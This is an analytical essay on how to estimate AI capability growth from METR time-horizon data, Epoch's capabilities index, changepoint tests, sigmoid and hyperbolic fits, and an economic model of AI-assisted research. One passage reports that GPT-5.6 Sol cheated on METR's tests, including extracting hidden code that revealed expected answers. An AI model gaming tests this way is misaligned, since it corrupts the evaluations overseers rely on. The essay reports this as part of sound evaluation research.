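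| Data used | Doubling time, original suite (days) | Doubling time, version 1.1 (days) | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth at these three rates would raise it to about 19, 37 or 92 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, notes that the 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the writer's forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative.

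A long window may include years when growth was slower, which biases the estimate of the current rate. A short window avoids that bias but leaves few points, so chance has a larger effect and the shortest window isn't necessarily best. Suppose capability grew by two doublings a year until two years ago and by three a year since then. A new system appears every two months, and each departs from the trend by half a doubling on average, independently of the others. The next table shows how well a straight line would recover the current rate of three doublings a year.

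| Length of window (years) | Random error | Bias | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.09 | −0.50 | 0.51 |

(The combined error is the square root of the squared random error plus the squared bias.)

The best window here starts six months before the change, because including those months reduces the squared random error by about 0.03 and adds only 0.01 in squared bias. But a forecaster could find this window only if they already knew when the growth rate changed and by how much. If the departures were permanent, the random error would also fall more slowly as the window grew.

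*METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that only six data points supported the faster 2024 trend in METR's original report. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart, and their confidence intervals overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly more capable. This is a fair objection to reading much into any single year of the chart, but a weaker one to the whole series, since both suites give a much shorter doubling time from 2024 onwards than from 2019.

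### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A forecaster can also estimate the changepoint from the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* did this for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, and for each one fitted two straight segments that met at that date. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. That is a speed-up of 85%, which Epoch's summary gives as 90%.

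To measure the uncertainty, Epoch repeated the analysis on data sets made by drawing models at random from the original one, with replacement. The 90% intervals ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. So the analysis supports some acceleration, but the increase could be anywhere from modest to roughly threefold.

Two segments will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the models with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise each extra parameter. The two-segment model scored better on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Epoch converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of a break. However, AIC favours complicated models too much when there are few observations. The standard small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for a model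 with k parameters and n observations. With Epoch's parameter counts of two and four, and 17 observations, this correction reduces the ratio to about 4. Even that may be too high, because counting the break date as one ordinary parameter doesn't fully account for a search through thousands of dates.

When Epoch resampled the data, a trend with a break again scored better than steady growth, on AIC in 90% of the data sets and on BIC in about 80%. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often steady growth would produce an apparent break by chance.

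Ho and colleagues addressed that question for a similar method. They generated artificial benchmark scores, estimated each model's capability from them, and fitted a line with one break at the best-fitting date. Their detector reported an acceleration if the slope after the break was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, it found a true doubling of the slope within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the data contained none, with rates between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

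With a false-positive rate of 38%, a detection would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 50% to only about 72%, even if the detector never missed one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further study. On real data, it found a break in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold. The 38% doesn't apply directly to Epoch's analysis, which used AIC and BIC to assess the break instead of a ratio of slopes. But both methods search a short series for the most favourable date, so they are likely to find some breaks that aren't there.

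Other measures provide some support. Epoch cites a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch fitted each candidate trend to the early data, tested its predictions on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. An index made from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the first appeared in September 2024.)

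These measures are not independent, because they share many models and all lean towards programming and mathematics. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons is a shared measurement artefact. Benchmark designers choose tasks partly in response to what current models can do, so the tasks and the models don't develop separately. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the artefact would be large enough to explain the acceleration.

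Epoch AI has revised its description of the change. Its April report found that separate lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions overall. Its September 2026 update put growth at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

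That gap could help explain why Epoch's first analysis dated the change five months before the first reasoning model. Its two segments had to meet, so they could only approximate a sudden jump with a steeper slope that began earlier. A one-off jump and a lasting increase in the growth rate have very different implications for the next few years. With a dozen or so models on either side of the change, the estimated size of each depends heavily on the form of the fitted trend.

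Changes near the end of the record are even harder to identify, because there is little later data to confirm them. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one apparent sign of a new acceleration is a single data point, which might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute.

### When the measurements change

Revising scores can change the measured trend even if the AI systems haven't changed. Growth would look faster if METR raised its recent time horizons and lowered its old ones, though multiplying every horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged.

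In moving to version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions or time estimates of 53 others. Its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time measured between those two systems alone fell from 188 days to 148.

The new suite is probably better, since it has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. But METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. The doubling times of 165 and 131 days since 2023 therefore estimate two different quantities, and a reader who didn't know the suite had changed could easily mistake the revision for an acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treats the update as confirming the faster trend since 2024. But most of the evidence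 concerns the same systems and 155 of the same tasks, so the update supports that trend much less strongly than results from new systems would.

METR also switched the software that runs its evaluations from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 after the switch, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Those differences include ordinary variation between runs, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software. On the new suite, three systems had nearly identical horizons with either program.

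The long trend has a different problem. It joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later systems. Version 1.1 lowered the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 that METR retested, by 35% and 57%. If it would also have lowered the estimate for GPT-3.5, the combined series understates growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and exaggerates any later acceleration.

A further revision followed in March. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the original fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep success curves. METR had been maximising

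10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

where β is the steepness of a system's curve. The penalty made every curve too shallow. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the long end of the suite, and a shallower curve reaches that point later. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong systems, while it tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

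A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, and it affects the trend more when the window is shorter. If the cut applied in full to the newest system and not at all to the oldest, the doubling time would rise from 131 to 136 days between two systems three years apart, and from 89 to 97 days between two systems one year apart. Later estimates suggest that the long-run trend changed little. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023, though those fits also include newer systems.

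Other reasonable choices would also change the most recent points. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, but at only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Most other systems' horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%. A rough adjustment for errors in the recorded human times lowers the private-task estimate for Opus 4.6 further, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, the two changes lower what was then the newest point on the chart by more than one doubling. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, and most of the alternatives it tried stayed within its wide confidence intervals. But they mostly lower the newest estimates, so they would tend to reduce the latest growth rate.

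The ECI changes more often because Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new benchmark results can alter the scores of old models. Between the edition with data up to December 2025 and the one from September 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 140.5 to 143.0 and o4-mini from 144.9 to 146.4, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. GPT-5 stayed at its fixed score of 150. Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days after GPT-5, so its revision alone reduced the growth rate between them from 14 points a year to 11. The revision was well within the uncertainty of Gemini 3 Pro's score, so a growth rate calculated over three months is unreliable.

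Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also fixes part of the trend. The two are always 20 points apart, so growth between their release dates is 17.7 points a year in every edition. If new data suggest unusually large gains in this period, the index can show them only by reducing the growth before and after it.

An estimated trend also depends on which models are included. The website Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment measures the benchmark trend with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, METR's figure for that trend is higher than the one in Anthropic's published documentation, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

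## Can the record tell exponential growth from faster or slower growth?

A time horizon that doubles at fixed intervals follows a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The line would bend upwards if growth were faster than exponential, because each doubling would take less time than the last, and downwards if growth were approaching a ceiling. The competing curves differ most near the ends of the record, so a forecaster looking for a bend depends heavily on the newest points, which METR can measure least precisely.

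### How uncertain are the newest horizons?

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* noted.

Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a system's time horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks, and METR has one independent result on each of five such tasks. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/5), or 0.22. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, which is typical of recent systems, this corresponds to an error of about 1.5 doublings in the horizon. The 95% range would then extend a factor of about 7.5 in each direction. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range, but only if the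 logistic curve keeps its shape at lengths where METR has hardly any tasks.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping (METR, 2026). It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to every resampled data set. Resampling whole tasks is important because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of curve would imply if attempts were independent.

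| System | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version 1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 2.7 |

The intervals extend much further above the estimates than below them. METR estimates a horizon by finding the task length at which successes give way to failures, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. If a bootstrap sample leaves out most of the long tasks that a system failed, little remains to limit the estimate of its horizon from above.

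Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, wrote in a January note on the measure's limitations that its error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction and had widened as systems neared the top of the suite (METR, 2026). He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between systems are a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all of the systems.

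Even so, the comparisons are weak. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. But the interval around that estimate starts at 5 hours, just below the estimate for Opus 4.5. Lee seems right to have concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended on what METR counted as a success. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more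 than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these attempts, and considered none of them a reliable measure of what Sol could do. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or nearly 20 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months.

### What does a tenfold increase in horizon mean?

A well-measured set of horizons could still have a misleading shape if task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's curve with a flexible function of it:

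log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here α is the ability of an AI system, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f can rise steeply or gently but never fall, and both f and β are the same for every system. In a fuller version of the model, each task has its own difficulty, scattered around f, and tasks in the same family can resemble each other.

The estimated f is close to a straight line except in the flat region from 2 to 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. Suppose ability rises steadily, at a rate that normally doubles the horizon every four months, but f is only a quarter as steep in the flat region. The horizon would double 3.9 times there in about 4 months, compared with nearly 16 months for the same number of doublings elsewhere. A forecaster would see a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown, though ability had grown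 at the same rate throughout. The record would appear to bend upwards if it ended in the flat region and downwards if it began there.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Both versions beat the comparison model on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the corrected horizons for these systems were outside METR's 95% intervals. The models nearly agreed for the strongest systems. The correction therefore changes the shape of the trend around 2023 and 2024 much more than it changes the latest horizons.

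METR had also tried alternatives to its standard curve. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, found that giving all systems the same slope improved predictions on tasks left out of the fit, but fitting a separate flexible curve to each system did not. Nguyen and Fithian used Barry's shared-slope curve as their comparison model. They probably did better than his flexible curves because they estimated a single shape from all 26 systems.

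Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart matches these estimates more closely than it matches the corrected horizons from their models. A straight line on the chart is therefore good evidence that ability, as this type of model measures it, has risen at a steady rate. It is weaker evidence that the length of feasible tasks has grown exponentially, because that also depends on f. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their models don't use release dates.

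The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and f could take any shape beyond that. If f flattened again, steady gains in ability would produce another burst of growth in horizons, whereas if it steepened, horizons would appear to level off.

### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combined METR's two steps, estimating the horizons and fitting the trend, into one Bayesian model. The model comes from item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The standard equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with tasks in place of benchmarks.

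Moss modeled a task's difficulty as rising in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, plus a random amount for each task. METR's method has no such random term, so it treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard.

Moss then modeled ability as a function of release date and tried four shapes. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Quadratic growth in ability makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially. A power law can produce either kind of horizon growth, and a saturating curve makes ability approach a ceiling.

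To compare them, Moss estimated how well each model would predict results that it had not seen, using the expected log predictive density. This score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to observations when they are left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points over the whole data set, a difference that Moss treats as negligible, and the predicted success rates were equally accurate. The forecasts were far apart:

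| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years | 95% credible interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

(The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it for a fully automated programmer.)

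Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the choice of curve, which is larger than some of the intervals. The intervals are also too narrow because, as Moss points out, the model treats the human times as known exactly.

The near-equal scores are a little less informative than they look, because this kind of test usually leaves out one result at a time. The prediction then depends mostly on the same system's other results and hardly at all on the trend. Leaving out every result from the newest systems would be a harder test of the trend, but there would be only a few such systems to predict.

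Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the data had added almost nothing to what Moss had assumed. We can see why from the simplest such curve, a hyperbola:

H(t) = A / (t_c − t)^m.

A hyperbolic curve proportional to (t_c − t)^(−m) reaches infinity at the date t_c, and its doubling time at any earlier date t is approximately 0.69 × (t_c − t)/m. If the singularity is still far away, this doubling time changes little over a short record. Suppose a horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the start of a two-year record, and the singularity is ten years after the start. The best straight line through the horizon's logarithm is then off by at most about 0.12 doublings, whereas the confidence interval for a single recent system is at least 2 doublings wide.

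### What METR's statisticians replied

Kwa objected to the starting date, because Moss had used only the version 1.1 data and METR's record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected the more strongly curved models to fit the early systems badly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit best over the full period.

Moss added the older data and refitted all four models. Their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The older systems also added a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which none of the smooth curves fit. So the best shape was still unclear with the longer record, which also has the drawback of any long window that spans a change in the growth rate. Kwa's argument is stronger against the extreme curves. A curve that bends sharply enough to reach a singularity within a year or two has to be much flatter in its early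 years than METR's record is.

Kwa and Barry also challenged Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The dispute is about which tasks the 80% refers to. A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

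The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on the average task of a given length, but half the tasks are harder by 2 units of log-odds and half are easier by 2. Its chance is 35% on the harder tasks and 97% on the easier ones, which averages to 66%. When the chance on the average task is 50%, the two effects cancel and the definitions agree.

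Moss had assumed that METR reported typical horizons. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because it fits one curve to all tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones. For what he took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes for Moss's typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. Barry's own Bayesian model, which used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading systems.

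He suspected that the difference came from tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions. Moss had included those tasks when calculating the spread, and Barry had not. METR estimated how long they would take, and errors in those estimates make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied in difficulty than they are. Barry recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

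Moss accepted that METR's method doesn't produce typical horizons, but not that it produces marginal ones. Barry's explanation seems the more likely reason for the tenfold gap, although neither analysis fully models the errors in human times. In Moss's results, changing from the typical to the marginal 80% horizon delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by about 20 months with linear growth and 10 months with quadratic growth. The choice of horizon doesn't help to decide between linear and quadratic growth.

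### The case for a ceiling

METR originally argued that growth was exponential because a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon explained 98% of the variation. This exponential curve fitted substantially better than linear growth or a hyperbola. METR also tried a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and reported that its inflection point (the date after which growth in absolute terms starts to slow) was far in the future.

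METR's trend covered more than 12 doublings from 2019 to late 2025. Over that range, a line with an R² of 0.98 still misses a typical point by about half a doubling, which is enough to hide a gentle bend.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They concluded that the data didn't support exponential growth, and called a plateau plausible but not proven. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

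Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error for GPT-5 (137 minutes) counts more than 600 times as much as a 10% error for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). The half-dozen newest systems therefore largely determine the curve. Their horizons rose by fairly even amounts in minutes between late 2024 and late 2025, as they would in the middle of a sigmoid.

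The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR had not chosen its curve to minimise errors in minutes and the sigmoid has an extra parameter.

A 2025 comparison of hyperbolic and exponential curves had the same problem. The hyperbola appeared to fit better, but it was fitted to values in minutes and the exponential to their logarithms. When both were fitted the same way, the exponential had the smaller error on either scale.

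Ge and colleagues also proposed a second, more interesting model. It gives each system a base capability and, if it is a reasoning model, a reasoning capability that multiplies the base:

H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own sigmoid over time. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, METR's straight line consists of two successive sigmoids, with reasoning beginning to contribute as gains from larger models and more data faded.

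Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids, one for each technology, rises exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. Between those points, by their approximation, the growth rate declines steadily as one technology after another plateaus. Sustained exponential growth would need a continuing supply of new technologies, each about as important as reasoning. METR's horizons can't show whether another will arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

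### The case for a singularity

Several forecasters have fitted hyperbolas instead. One fitted METR's 50% horizons up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the resulting date for the singularity depended largely on the power m that the forecaster assumed. It was November 2025 if m was 1, May 2026 if m was 2, and November 2026 if m was 3. Powers above 3 fitted the data better and gave still later dates.

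*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies a hyperbola to a different quantity. METR fitted a logistic curve to its human testers as well as to AI systems, and the post defines a system's human-relative horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. Below that length the system is more reliable than the testers, and above it they are more reliable than the system. If the log-odds of success are α + β log₂ t for the system and α_h + β_h log₂ t for the humans, the crossing is at

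log₂ t = (α_h − α) / (β − β_h).

Both slopes are negative. For GPT-5, the crossing was at 269 minutes, about twice its ordinary 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's measure doubled every 7 months over the same period.

The argument for a singularity is that the human-relative horizon becomes infinite when its denominator reaches zero, which happens once a system's success rate falls with task length at the same rate as humans' does. The system's 50% horizon would become infinite only if its success rate stopped falling with task length altogether, which is much less plausible. The Akaike criterion, corrected for small samples, also favoured a hyperbola for the human-relative horizon and an exponential for METR's 50% horizon. The fitted hyperbola reached infinity in 2026. According to the post, these comparisons were sensitive to which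 systems it included, and it had left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The human-relative horizon is very sensitive to small errors. It was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes for the next system, Opus 4.5. The slope for Opus 4.5 was −0.40 and the human slope was −0.38, so the denominator was close to zero and a tiny error in either slope could change the result enormously. The weakly identified ratio a/b has the same problem. When the post assumed that humans would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, the horizon for Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. METR thinks its testers were poorly motivated, so a correction of that size is quite possible. The post advises against taking the 444 billion figure literally.

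### Which forecasts have later systems ruled out?

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but we can estimate it. A sigmoid that starts near zero is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The inflection date falls between those releases, so the ceiling must have been about 200 minutes.

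Opus 4.5's estimated horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, already above this ceiling. The model came out days after the last system in the fit, and METR had published its horizon before the paper appeared. But the interval around the estimate went down to 109 minutes, so the estimate didn't refute the ceiling by itself.

METR tested later systems on version 1.1, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A similar adjustment would raise the sigmoid's ceiling to about 310 minutes (5.2 hours). The interval for Opus 4.6 starts slightly below that, but the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, and the lowest of METR's three figures for Sol is 11.3 hours. The lower ends of these intervals are more reliable than the upper ends because METR has far more tasks below 8 hours than above 16. Together, these results rule out a plateau at the level the sigmoid implied.

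The model with separate base and reasoning capabilities is harder to rule out. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast is nearly the same as METR's exponential until July 2026. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would by then be roughly 7 hours on the original suite, or 10 to 11 hours on version 1.1. Reasoning would be at about half of its ceiling and the base close to its own, so the time horizon could little more than double again, to a ceiling of around 20 hours. That ceiling is well within the interval for Mythos Preview. The second-hand report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of one working week would contradict the model if the result is confirmed and the tasks are comparable.

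Some forecasts of faster growth have also failed. The singularity dates of November 2025 and May 2026 passed while METR was still measuring finite horizons, and nothing reported by late November 2026 suggests that the third date was right either. A commenter in the discussion that tdo began pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Its faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, about 2.5 doublings lower.

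| Forecast | Last system in the data | What it implied | Position after later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Ceiling of about 3 hours, or 5 on version 1.1 | Ruled out |
| Base and reasoning sigmoids | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Ceiling of very roughly 20 hours on version 1.1 | In doubt, but not ruled out |
| Hyperbola, 50% horizon | GPT-5 | Singularity in November 2025, May 2026 or November 2026 | These dates failed, but later ones remain possible |
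| Hyperbola, human-relative horizon | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Better than METR's testers at every length during 2026 | Not testable without stronger human results and longer tasks |
| Moss's four curves | GPT-5.2 | Similar paths at first, then wide disagreement | Undecided |

These failures rule out particular ceilings and dates, but not whole families of curves. A sigmoid with a higher ceiling or a hyperbola with a later singularity could fit the longer record about as well as an exponential does, because a distant ceiling has little effect on the early part of a curve.

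The record is consistent with exponential growth, but it has not tested it strictly. Mythos Preview came about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. If we start from the version 1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5 and apply METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, we get expected horizons for Mythos Preview of about 9, 11 and 16 hours. All three fall within its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The measurement can't distinguish between these growth rates, so it can't detect a gradual change in one of them either.

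METR's current suite is also better at detecting slow growth than fast growth. If horizons had stopped at 3 or 5 hours, the suite could have shown it clearly. If they are now growing faster than exponentially, METR would see a series of systems with horizons above 16 hours but couldn't reliably rank them. A plateau at 40 hours would look much the same. In January, METR had already noted that version 1.1 contained relatively few tasks the latest systems couldn't do.

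The longer tasks in METR's November update should help. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A trend measured on automatically scored tasks may therefore not apply to more open-ended work.

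OpenAI's internal records provide a separate check on tasks much shorter than METR's upper limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two rates at each date gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of roughly five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

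*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real work has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The rough calculation is consistent with this, but it depends heavily on the assumed curve, because an 80% horizon of 15 minutes is far shorter than the shortest tasks in those figures. The 50% figures suggest a growth rate not far from METR's, though the horizons themselves are much shorter. These figures cover only two dates, so they can't show whether that rate is rising or falling.

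## Can the strength of AI's feedback on its own development be estimated?

AI companies now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI systems. If this assistance is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. A trend line fitted to capability scores can't show whether that will happen. Forecasters need a model of how research produces improvements, and most of them start from the one that the economist Charles Jones introduced for innovation in general in 1995. For AI it is

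dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β).

Here R is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power (compute) to train a model of a given capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one measure by which the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The parameter λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves.

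### What steady growth can and can't reveal

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = R^λ A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_R − βg_A,

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and

g_A / g_R = λ/β.

This ratio is called the return to research. If effort and efficiency both grow 2.5-fold a year, the return is 1. But the data would be the same whether λ and β were both 0.5 or both 1. A record of perfectly steady growth therefore determines only the ratio, however long or precise the record is.

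The ratio doesn't determine how quickly progress would respond to AI assistance. Suppose AI systems doubled research effort overnight. Efficiency's growth rate would immediately rise by 41% if λ is 0.5, because 2^0.5 is 1.41, and by 100% if λ is 1. With a return of 1, efficiency would eventually be double what it would have been without the extra effort in both cases, but reaching that level would take about twice as long with the lower λ.

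Only departures from steady growth can separate λ from β. Suppose a breakthrough pushes g_A slightly above its steady rate. The difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster than growing research effort can offset, and g_A falls back toward its steady rate. The excess shrinks at a rate of βg_A, which in steady growth equals λg_R. With effort growing 2.5-fold a year, g_R is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If λ is 0.5, the excess shrinks at a rate of 0.46 a year. It falls to 37% of its original size in about 2.2 years (1/0.46) and to 10% in five years. A five-year series can therefore cover little more than one such episode.

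Even a clear episode contains little information. Suppose growth starts 20% above its steady rate of 2.5-fold a year. After a year, it is still 12% above if λ and β are both 0.5, and 7% above if both are 1. After five years, efficiency has risen about 100-fold in either case, and the two levels differ by only 16%. No existing measure of algorithmic efficiency is nearly precise enough to detect that difference.

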